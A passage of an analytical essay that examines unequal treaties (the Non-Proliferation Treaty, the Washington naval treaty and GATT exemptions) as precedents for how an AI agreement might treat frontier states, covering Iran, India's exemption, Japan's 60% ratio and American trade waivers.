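Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's governing board has found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States says Iran has enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Robichaud thinks Iran might have a bomb by now if it had followed the rules for longer, because the treaty lets members enrich uranium for peaceful use. In 2018 the United States left the separate agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

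The United States and Israel have since attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. Iran's own breaches count against the non-nuclear states' record, but the attacks are a separate problem because the United States, which has the special right, used force against the inspected facilities of a state without it. Some governments may conclude that cheating is dangerous, and others that accepting inspectors offers little protection.

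### What the five did with their own weapons

Article VI of the treaty calls for negotiations to end the arms race "at an early date". Seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature, arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, puts the worldwide peak lower, at some 50,000, and the 2023 total at about 13,000.

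On either count, the fall was very large, but most of it came after the superpowers' rivalry eased, which suggests that Article VI was not the main cause. American and Russian leaders made many of the cuts through bilateral agreements. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald points out in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the Obama administration was committing to an expensive modernisation of the American arsenal while it was securing the treaty's ratification. Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact to cooperate on maintaining their nuclear arsenals.

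The non-nuclear states had one scheduled chance to use their consent as leverage, in 1995, when the treaty's first term ended. Several Arab states would not accept a permanent treaty without some action on Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. Tannenwald reports that these states would have insisted on a vote on the extension if there had been no resolution on the Middle East.

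The conference made the treaty permanent and adopted a set of principles on disarmament, a stronger review process and the Middle East resolution. Tannenwald says the principles specified for the first time that the aim was to eliminate nuclear weapons, not just to negotiate about them.

| Promise made in 1995 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests | Negotiators finished it in 1996, but too few of the required states have ratified it for it to take effect |
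| Talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons | No treaty; Pakistan later blocked the talks |
| Efforts towards eliminating nuclear weapons | All parties agreed on thirteen practical steps in 2000, but the United States and other nuclear states refused to acknowledge them as an obligation in 2005 |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The parties agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on it in 2012, which did not take place |

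The exchange was lopsided because the non-nuclear states made their legal duty permanent immediately, in return for political promises that depended on later decisions by the five nuclear-weapon states and by states outside the treaty. Egypt had helped win Arab and non-aligned support for the permanent extension in 1995. Its ambassador, Hisham Badr, later said that Middle Eastern states felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized", and in 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting.

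In 2017 a group of non-nuclear states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. The treaty avoids the NPT's inequality by banning the weapons for every member on equal terms. Nye counts 91 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. Supporters hope the treaty will make the weapons harder to defend politically, though that is slower and less certain than removing them.

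New START expired in February 2026. No agreement now limits the American and Russian arsenals, for the first time since 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Russia proposed that both sides keep to the old limits for another year, but the United States did not take this up. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that China is building up its forces faster and that France has announced an expansion of its nuclear programme.

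### Two disputes at the 2026 conference

The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks in New York. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the immediate obstacle to consensus was a line in the document saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the line, but Iran refused to accept it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the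 document forward because he knew there was no consensus.

The five had a separate quarrel with much of the membership over disarmament. Despite their disagreements with one another, they worked together to remove commitments from the draft. The United Nations record of the closing session lists what had gone or become weaker by the final version, including:

- references to the urgency of disarmament;
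- criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals;
- a successor to New START;
- stronger wording on legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states;
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely.

The last deletion bears most directly on whether the special right will ever end. The five nuclear-weapon states refused to accept that sentence, even though nothing in the treaty depends on it and keeping it would not have required them to dismantle any weapons.

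The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. The Arms Control Association notes that this was weaker than Article VI, which already requires negotiations. The non-nuclear states won one argument with the United States, keeping support for the test ban treaty in the draft.

The argument over Iran prevented a consensus, while the five's resistance left little to agree on. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to join the final draft, but that draft still contained the line that Iran refused to accept. Even if every government had agreed to it, the text would have committed the five to less than the treaty does. Chatham House thinks that the conference might have failed to reach agreement even without the dispute over Iran, because Russia's objections to passages on North Korea and Ukraine had upset several other governments.

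The United States then proposed to save the section on a stronger review process by adopting it as a separate decision. Under that section, other parties would have questioned the nuclear states in person about their national reports. Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal, and China argued that the conference could not adopt one part of a package on its own. The next review conference is in 2031.

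The treaty's legal duties continue whether or not a conference agrees on a document, so the three failures to agree do not release any member from them. But those failures make it harder for members to tighten the rules or hold the five nuclear-weapon states to Article VI.

### Does unfairness make states defect?

Many non-nuclear states have called the treaty unjust from the start. Argentina early on called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended his country's 1998 nuclear tests in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, also used the phrase "nuclear apartheid", as did an Iranian ambassador objecting to an international nuclear fuel bank.

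Nye, who had run American nonproliferation policy under President Carter, defended unequal rights in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985) and again in a column for the Taipei Times (2005). He argues that nobody can disinvent the bomb, and that if every country agreed to disarm, the successful cheaters would most likely be secretive authoritarian states. He adds that more nuclear states would mean more chances of accidents and of theft by terrorists. Since other countries would bear those risks, he concludes, a government cannot treat the bomb as purely its own business.

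Nye thinks impartial governments could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons on four conditions. The nuclear states should keep the weapons only for self-defence and take special steps to make their use less likely. The weapons should help to preserve the independence of all states, not serve imperial expansion. The nuclear states should also reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit. In 2005 he thought the treaty came close to meeting these conditions.

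That is harder to maintain now. In *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls Russia's nuclear threats against Ukraine a clear violation of assurances it had given to non-nuclear states, and in particular to Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s. Russia's conduct seems to fail Nye's conditions that nuclear weapons serve only self-defence and help to preserve the independence of all states. Rohlfing was responding to Nye's *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, which sets out related conditions for nuclear deterrence, such as reducing reliance on nuclear weapons over time. She calls those conditions laudable but unachievable.

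Nye's 2005 condition, that nuclear states reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit, is too flexible to be much of a safeguard, because those states judge what the conditions permit. He says Article VI cannot require prompt disarmament unless that would improve stability, but a state that wants to keep its weapons can nearly always find a reason why disarming would be destabilising.

Christopher Ford (2011), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, goes further than Nye and argues that fairness is the wrong test. If nuclear weapons threaten humanity's survival, what matters is whether anyone uses them, and giving them to more countries would be more equal but also more dangerous. He also argues that critics who call the arrangement unfair often contradict themselves by saying the weapons have no real use, since a country without them would then have lost very little.

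Ford makes a strong argument against the idea that inequality entitles more states to build nuclear weapons. His argument does less to justify keeping existing arsenals, and he accepts that whether anyone should have them is a real moral question. He also concedes that complaints about unfairness will keep affecting diplomacy, whatever their merit.

Another political scientist, Jeffrey Knopf, examined that practical effect in a journal article, *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012), and in a shorter Belfer Center brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*. He distinguishes a direct link, in which the nuclear states' behaviour leads another state to seek the bomb, from an indirect one. In the indirect link, their behaviour makes states that do not want the bomb less willing to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for someone else to build one.

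Knopf also considers two objections. One is that states decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on regional threats, so disarmament by the five is irrelevant. He replies that the threatening neighbour may be one of the five, and notes that Indian elites often cite China's weapons as a reason for India's. The other is that American allies might build their own bombs if disarmament made them lose confidence in American protection.

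The second objection is the best argument that the special right helped to secure compliance. If American weapons reassured Japan and West Germany, the inequality kept some potential nuclear states from wanting a bomb. Knopf's research on security guarantees weakens this argument. He found that allies tend to judge a guarantee by their relationship with Washington and how closely they cooperate on defence, and pay less attention to the size of the arsenal. That finding would support keeping some weapons, but not any particular number.

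Knopf concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would help nonproliferation, but probably only modestly. He finds fairness the strongest reason to expect disarmament to affect nonproliferation, because people who feel that someone has broken a bargain often refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them. He adds that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep some forever. This may explain why the five got so little credit for their large cuts after the Cold War.

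Tannenwald offers evidence of the indirect effect. Non-nuclear states have resisted stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and limits on producing their own nuclear fuel. A Brazilian delegate argued in 2013 that the parties should avoid anything that widened the imbalance between nuclear and non-nuclear states. South Korean leaders thought it unfair that the United States let Japan enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel while asking South Korea to do neither. Tannenwald accepts that security and commercial interests also play a part. South Korea, for example, hoped to export nuclear technology.

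There is much less evidence that resentment causes states to build bombs. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa jointly criticised the treaty's five nuclear powers after the 2026 conference, and none of the six has nuclear weapons. India had a grievance, but it also had China next door, and it did not defect from the treaty because it had never accepted it. North Korea and Iran had powerful enemies.

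Resentment therefore seems to have made the treaty harder to improve, but not to have caused many states to leave. Even that effect has been limited, because most members have accepted the Additional Protocol. Brazil and Egypt, two of the most persistent critics, are among those that have not.

The more serious risk may lie ahead. Thomas Doyle argues in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics* (2010) that non-nuclear states could justify tolerating the double standard temporarily to prevent a nuclear disaster, but not permanently. Tannenwald similarly says that the inequality must have an end, even if a distant one. If they are right, the states that comply today do so partly because they still expect the special right to end, and the 2026 draft gave them less reason to expect it.

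### India's exemption

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, more than seven years after the treaty's cut-off date, and tested again in 1998. It could join only as a non-nuclear state, which would have meant giving up its weapons. It said it would sign if the five accepted a firm timetable for giving up theirs. Any of the five could have vetoed an amendment to admit it as a nuclear state.

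The United States bypassed the NPT in July 2005, when President George W. Bush offered civilian nuclear trade to India, which had not joined the treaty. For about thirty years, the United States had refused such trade with non-members. The Bush administration wanted closer strategic ties with India and new business for American nuclear companies.

India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. Under its 2006 plan, 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building would come under permanent inspection by 2014. India decided which reactors counted as civilian and kept the other eight outside safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

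The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to approve an exception to its own rules, which it did in September 2008. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and building more. India did not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty or take on Article VI's duty to negotiate disarmament.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the US-India nuclear deal because it would bring more of the world's reactors under inspection. Tannenwald writes that India saw the deal as correcting an old injustice, but she is mostly critical of it herself. Exporters had set up the suppliers' group largely in response to India's first test, and they were now making an exception for India. Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had given up the bomb partly for access to civilian technology, and India now had that access while keeping its weapons.

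Imported fuel might also let India use more of its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. It then said it would block negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, arguing that India's new trade would widen the gap between their stockpiles. The negotiations were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so Pakistan could block them alone.

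China could have blocked the exemption in the suppliers' group, which also decides by consensus, but did not. It later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that the group's restrictions did not apply because its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan began before it joined the group in 2004. In effect, China claimed a grandfather right to give Pakistan some of what the group had given India. China has also opposed India's 2016 application to join the group, on the ground that India has not signed the NPT.

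The treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states, and the special right that came with it, did not change when India became too important for the United States and other exporters to exclude from nuclear trade. India got most of the practical benefits through a separate body, without the duties of treaty membership. This was much easier than amending the treaty, but it rewarded India for staying out and gave Pakistan a reason to obstruct another agreement.

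If the nuclear treaty had used a test of capability instead of a fixed date, India would have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, but so would Pakistan and North Korea. Any other government could have gained the same status by building nuclear weapons. The parties to an AI treaty that reserved the largest training runs for the United States and China would face the same choice between fixed membership and a capability test if a third country caught up.

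## Unequal fleets under the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of its strongest members, the United States and Britain, but allowed them larger fleets than the others. It is a closer precedent for an AI agreement that would restrain the frontier states themselves than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which put no limit on the arsenals of the five nuclear states. The Washington treaty halted a battleship race for more than a decade, until Japan, which had accepted a lower limit, decided to leave.

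### Rank in tons

The treaty mainly concerned capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that navies then expected to decide a war at sea. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets a total tonnage for each of the five members.

| Member | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Share of the American limit | Capital ships kept at first | Aircraft-carrier limit (tons) |
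|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 18 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 22 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 10 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship limits for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy work out to 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Most accounts shorten this to 5:5:3 because Japan's share was the hardest to agree on. Britain began above its limit and was to reduce its fleet to that level as it replaced old ships.

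The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship that was not on the treaty's lists, including those still under construction. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the ships useless for war, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. According to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, the original proposal would have destroyed over half of the three navies' combined capital-ship tonnage, built or building. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 112 capital ships that the three would have had by 1926, and the treaty's lists left them with 50. With a few exceptions, no member could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

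France had little say in the ratio. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records that on 5 December 1921 the French ambassador asked to join the three leading powers' talks, in case they settled a principle that would count against France later. An online encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, says that France first demanded 350,000 tons. Concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept half that.

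### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

In an essay in Goldstein and Maurer's collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada explains why the difference between 60% and 70% of American naval strength mattered so much. Japanese planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be at least 1.5 times as large as the fleet defending Japan. If Japan had 70% of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large, which was slightly too small. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough. According to the intelligence that reached Tokyo, American planners used the same threshold, so any ratio that made one navy feel safe would alarm the other.

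Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, led the delegation and accepted 60% anyway. He had drawn up Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but in 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. Asada says Kato decided to accept as soon as the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, announced the figures in November 1921. Kato thought avoiding war with the United States was the essence of national defence. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw an advantage for Japan in making the Americans reduce their fleet too.

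Whether the 60% ratio was a good deal for Japan depends on what would have happened without the treaty. StrategyPage projects that Japan would have completed 24 capital ships between 1914 and 1926, against 27 for the United States. Compared with those plans, 60% was a terrible deal, but Kato did not believe Japan could pay for the ships.

The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, argued instead that American wealth meant Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime, because the United States could build warships quickly once a war began. He also held that a sovereign state was entitled to equality and that 70% was already a concession, but the minister overruled him.

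In return, Japan got a freeze on bases. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by the American diplomat Pell, records a 1936 meeting at which an official read out minutes from 2 December 1921. In the minutes, Kato Tomosaburo asks Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, how he could justify 60% to the Japanese public, then suggests that the United States stop adding to its fortifications and bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii.

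Hughes agreed to consider the idea only as part of a wider Pacific settlement. The final Article XIX covered Guam and the Philippines but left out Hawaii. Britain accepted a freeze at Hong Kong, and Japan accepted one on Formosa (now Taiwan) and several other islands. A fleet needs fuel, docks and repairs near where it fights, so the freeze made the American advantage in ships much harder to use near Japan. Kato considered the freeze more important than the exact ratio.

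The Americans also knew how far Japan would compromise. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes a telegram of 28 November in which Tokyo authorised its delegation to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Yardley's secret codebreaking bureau in New York read it on 2 December, Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. Reading the weaker state's instructions is a different advantage from the one in the worked example, where the leader gained by concealing its outside option.

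The telegram probably gave Hughes confidence, but it does not seem to have decided the outcome. Kato revealed much the same thing the day Yardley's staff read the telegram, when he asked for help in defending 60% at home. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* also reported that month that Japan's foreign minister would yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement. And knowing Japan's minimum did not stop the United States from conceding the freeze on bases.

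### What the two leaders gave up

The United States gave up most of a building programme Congress had authorised in 1916, which could have made its navy stronger than Britain's. It also gave up the right to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Britain accepted equality with the United States after a long period as the world's leading naval power, and ended its twenty-year alliance with Japan.

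Britain and the United States both had good reasons to want a deal. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that a naval race would damage an economy already burdened by war debt. President Warren Harding told Hughes that if polite talks failed, "it's a race", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. But The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes considerable opposition to building more warships, led in Congress by Senator William Borah.

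The analyst Bruce Berkowitz therefore argues that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have stopped the race anyway. John Maurer disputes this in the collection he edited with Goldstein. Britain had already cancelled three capital ships without persuading the Americans to slow down, and attempts to negotiate limits had failed in 1919. By the winter of 1920–21, the British government had reluctantly decided to compete.

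Maurer makes a good case that a race was a real possibility. But given Berkowitz's point, the American alternative to a treaty seems to have been weaker than Harding made it sound, so Japan might have got somewhat better terms by holding out. On the first of the four questions, the higher limit was probably a condition of American membership, since the US Navy wanted a large margin over Japan. The wish to avoid an expensive race seems to have done more than the higher limit to get both leaders to negotiate.

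The leaders' record on the second question is fairly good. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley said the United States had never fortified the Philippines and that it would be absurd to start. General Stanley Embick said the army considered the islands indefensible, so by then the United States was giving up little by agreeing not to fortify them. Goldstein and Maurer even blame the treaty for slow American and British rearmament in the 1930s.

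### From battleships to cruisers

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but members could build as many as they liked. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the numbers of destroyers and submarines were also unlimited. Competition moved to these ships. Japanese planners came to regard the largest cruisers as semi-capital ships that would join submarines in wearing down an American fleet before the main battle.

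A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to close the gap, mostly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. The Japanese delegates were willing to accept 65% for cruisers and destroyers, but the navy's leaders in Tokyo rejected anything below 70%.

The London conference of 1930 extended the limits to the smaller ships. Japan received:

- 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, the type with eight-inch guns;
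- about 70% of the American total for all the smaller warships together;
- equality in submarines, but at 52,700 tons, when its navy wanted 78,000.

The United States also promised to leave three heavy cruisers unfinished until the treaty expired in 1936, which would keep Japan's actual ratio in heavy cruisers slightly above 70%. This helped the Japanese government defend the deal, but Japan's position would worsen if the members later renewed the same terms. Under the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties agreed to start no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. This time, British codebreakers deciphered Japanese messages, including two telegrams between Tokyo and the Japanese delegation that appear in documents from Aberystwyth University.

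Kato Kanji, who now headed the Naval General Staff, objected that Japan already had 74% of American strength in the smaller ships and more than 80% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi approved the treaty anyway. The navy then claimed that signing it had violated the emperor's right of supreme command, according to the National Diet Library, and an assassin fatally wounded Hamaguchi in November 1930.

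After 1933 a new navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out several senior officers who had supported the limits. Japan gave formal notice in December 1934, just in time to end the Washington treaty at its earliest expiry date, 31 December 1936. It also walked out of the next naval conference at the start of 1936.

### Did the ratio drive Japan out?

One explanation is that the lower ratio itself caused Japan to leave the treaty. Kato Kanji wept on the day Japan accepted the ratio and declared that his war with America had begun. He and his followers spent the next decade building a faction around that grievance. In 1933 Prime Minister Saito Makoto, an admiral himself, traced the navy's turmoil to Kato Kanji's hostility to the 1922 policy.

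The navy's job cuts caused resentment as well as the ratio, and equal limits would have required cuts too. The class that entered the naval academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Three of the young officers involved in a 1932 assassination plot came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

The rival explanation is that Japan's ambitions in Asia would have ended any naval treaty acceptable to the United States. The Japanese navy had treated the United States as its hypothetical enemy since 1907. In 1923 the Japanese government approved a defence policy that predicted a clash over China and American discrimination against Japanese immigrants. Japan broke with the wider Washington settlement through its actions in Manchuria in 1931, three years before it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty.

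*Far Eastern questions* (Capistrano, 2022) argues that none of the Washington treaties, including the Nine-Power Treaty on China, could have emerged without the others. This helps explain why the United States would not offer better naval terms later. The American negotiator Norman Davis complained in 1936 that his country had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for political stability but had received the opposite. In its December 1941 note breaking off talks, Japan blamed arrangements like the Nine-Power Treaty for the crisis in East Asia.

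The ratio was probably not the main problem, because the opposition in Japan grew stronger after the country got a better one, about 70% overall, in 1930. This evidence is imperfect because heavy cruisers, which the navy cared about most, formally stayed at 60%. But Kato Kanji had already decided that even 70% was not enough, and by 1936 Japan was demanding full equality.

Japan was not necessarily bound to leave. In 1928 a committee of senior officers under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo concluded that the Washington treaty was on the whole advantageous, because it limited the fleets of two countries with far greater industrial power. The emperor also wanted the 1930 treaty. The ratio probably helped the treaty's opponents defeat its supporters. Once the opponents were in charge, their aims in China required a fleet that the United States would not have accepted under any treaty.

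Resentment had a larger effect here than it seems to have had among the non-nuclear states. One reason may be that Japan could already build the ships the treaty denied it, while most non-nuclear states would have needed years to build a bomb. If so, an unequal agreement is most fragile when the state with the lower limit is strong enough to compete.

### A fixed ratio and a changing balance

Article XXI of the treaty let any member request a conference if it thought that new circumstances had affected its security, and it required the United States to call one after eight years to consider technical developments. But amendments required mutual agreement, so a state that wanted a larger share had to persuade the states that benefited from the existing ratio. The treaty had no rule for adjusting the ratio as fleets, wealth or technology changed.

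A formula would have helped only if the members had agreed on what to measure. In 1930 Kato Kanji counted Japan's existing ships, and by that measure the 60% ratio was out of date. American officials considered how many ships their country could build. At Geneva in 1927, Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones warned the Japanese that if they refused the 60% ratio for smaller ships, the United States would impose it through a building race backed by unlimited wealth. A ratio based on industrial capacity might well have given Japan less than 60%.

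An agreement that gave the United States and China fixed shares of training compute would face a similar dispute, since one side could want the shares based on existing data centres and the other on capacity to make chips. The treaty's record is also some evidence that arms control can work between unequal states, at least while the weaker one doubts that it could win an arms race.

On the fourth question, the special right ended, unlike the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The naval treaty had a fixed term, after which any member could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan could therefore escape its lower limit without breaking the treaty, but its departure also released the United States and Britain from their limits.

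## Exemptions for the largest economies in world trade rules

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 applied the same rules to every member, without a list of privileged members like the nuclear treaty's or a ranking like the naval treaty's. But the largest economies obtained exemptions for laws and industries that they would not expose to foreign competition. The United States obtained the most. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, ended most of these exemptions.

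GATT members promised to keep tariffs on listed goods below agreed ceilings and to charge every other member the same rate. Part II of the agreement dealt with other ways of keeping goods out. Article XI, for example, banned most import quotas, because a government could otherwise cut a tariff and then block the same goods with a quota.

### Laws that existed in 1947

Eight governments, including the United States, Britain, France and Canada, agreed in October 1947 to apply GATT provisionally from the start of 1948. They had to follow Part II only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". According to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, several delegations had warned that bringing GATT fully into force could take a long time. Without this exception for existing laws, the tariff cuts would probably have been delayed while governments changed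 their laws.

The drafters expected a broader charter for an International Trade Organization to replace GATT soon. The US Congress never approved that charter, so a clause meant for a short transition lasted 47 years.

This was a grandfather right, and any member with old laws could use it. Brazil, for example, kept taxes that favoured its own products over imports because a 1945 law required them. States that joined later received the same clause with a later date. In the 1950s, members asked one another which laws relied on the clause. The United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, Denmark and South Africa reported some, while Australia, Japan, Finland and Pakistan said they had none.

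The clause hurt foreign exporters, but later decisions limited the harm. In 1949 the members agreed that it covered only laws that left a government no choice. In 1989 Norway lost a case over its limits on apple and pear imports because its 1934 law allowed such limits but did not require them.

In 1984 a GATT panel further limited the grandfather right in a dispute with the United States. American copyright law had included a clause since 1891 that protected American printers from foreign competition. In 1976 Congress set the clause to expire in July 1982, then postponed the date. The panel ruled that the grandfather right was a "one-way street", meaning that once a state had moved its old law closer to GATT's rules, it could not move the law back, even to its 1947 terms.

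Panels could narrow the right but not abolish it, and it ended only when the members replaced GATT. The *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994), the version that binds WTO members, leaves out the clause.

### The 1955 waiver for American farm imports

The United States supported its farmers by keeping crop and dairy prices high, which attracted imports. Section 22 of the Agricultural Adjustment Act required the president to restrict imports that would interfere with the support programmes, which conflicted with Article XI of GATT. GATT allowed members to waive any obligation in exceptional circumstances by a two-thirds vote, so the United States asked for a waiver.

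In a November 1954 telegram, the U.S. State Department's negotiators said they wanted "as open-ended a waiver as possible". They thought other countries would accept loose terms if the United States promised to consult them before restricting their exports. Washington agreed to the principle of consultation but defined it as "discussion" and "explanation". Australia, a large farm exporter, was seriously considering leaving GATT at the time.

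In *Letter From the Vice Chairman of the Delegation to the Ninth Session*, Brown described a gloomy meeting with seven governments, including Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and Canada. All seven recognised that the United States would have to get its waiver, and Brown wrote that they were "simply bowing to superior strength". One delegate observed that the waiver would fail if more than ten countries voted against it, and asked how to decide which ones should have the privilege of doing so.

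Brown suggested accepting a time limit, partly because the United States was pressing European countries to accept one on their own import quotas. The final waiver of March 1955 had no time limit. The Europeans, by contrast, had to seek approval for each quota, show that removing it would cause severe hardship, report every year and guarantee a minimum volume of imports.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting, Washington, March 15, 1955* (1955), Brown told officials that the others had agreed because they believed Congress would otherwise refuse to let the United States join the Organization for Trade Cooperation, a proposed permanent body to run GATT. He added that the organisation would not come into existence without the United States.

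Congress never approved American membership, and the organisation never came into existence. In the *Trade Agreements Extension Act of 1955*, Congress declared that it was neither approving nor disapproving GATT. The other members had granted the waiver first and did not get what they expected in return. The waiver may still have helped keep the United States in GATT, but without it the country would more likely have stayed and openly broken Article XI, since American law required the restrictions.

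Under the waiver's terms, the United States had to relax each restriction once circumstances no longer required it. Like the nuclear states' duty to negotiate disarmament, this duty had no deadline, and the United States itself judged when a restriction was no longer needed. GATT's *United States Import Restrictions on Agricultural Products* (1984) found that limits still covered cotton, peanuts, dairy products and sugar. Some members of the working party complained that dairy imports had a minimal share of the American market, and that American surpluses had grown despite a 1955 undertaking to bring production into line with demand.

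The American representative replied that the United States had considerably reduced the restrictions over the years and could not solve the problems of farm trade alone. Another member warned that a permanent waiver might weaken every country's motive to solve them. The United States also had some control over legal challenges. The Geneva trade bulletin SUNS (1988) reported that it blocked a European request for a panel on the waiver that year.

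The Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO, ended the waiver after forty years. The new farm agreement required members to turn their quotas into tariffs and limit their subsidies. The United States gave up the waiver as part of a deal that also limited European export subsidies, as American farmers wanted. Many of the tariffs that replaced quotas were high enough to keep most imports out, so foreign farmers gained less than the rule change might suggest.

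### Textile quotas

In 1959 the United States told GATT members that a sudden rise in imports of a few products could cause serious economic, political and social problems. This was called "market disruption". GATT already had safeguards for import surges. But according to the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, a working party doubted, because of "political and psychological elements in the problem", that these safeguards would persuade some importing countries to give up their irregular restrictions.

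Textiles became the main exemption. President Kennedy wanted Congress to authorise much wider tariff cuts and needed votes from states with textile mills. In 1961 the American government organised an agreement that let countries limit imports of cotton textiles. Longer-lasting agreements followed, and from 1974 the Multifibre Arrangement extended the system to wool and synthetic fibres.

Importing governments negotiated a separate quota with each exporting country, which departed from GATT's ban on quotas and its requirement of equal treatment. The United States, Western Europe and Canada all used the system. The cost fell mostly on exporters in Asia and other developing regions, and on shoppers in rich countries. A few small exporters benefited because the quotas also limited their stronger competitors.

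In the Uruguay Round, one of developing countries' main demands was an end to the quotas in return for accepting new rules on intellectual property and services. The phase-out took ten years, and importing countries could wait until the last day, 1 January 2005, to free almost half of the trade from quotas. By then the quota system, which began with a one-year agreement, had lasted more than four decades.

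### The exemption for coastal shipping

The Jones Act of 1920 reserves shipping between American ports for vessels built in the United States. The grandfather clause had protected this law, and removing the clause would have left the law open to challenge. GATT 1994 therefore exempts existing laws that bar foreign-built ships from commercial use in a country's own waters. The exemption names no country, but negotiators wrote it with the Jones Act in mind, and the United States claimed it in December 1994.

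The United States must report ship orders and deliveries every year, and members review whether the conditions that justified the exemption still exist. In the WTO's *Five-Year Review of the Exemption Provided Under Paragraph 3 of the GATT* (1999), the American government argued that the conditions still existed because the navy depended on shipyards that also built and repaired commercial vessels. Japan's delegate called the exemption "a serious deviation" from WTO principles at a 2007 meeting, according to Lloyd's List's *US faces grilling over Jones Act exemption* (2007). Foreign shipyards lose business, and American companies pay more to move goods by sea.

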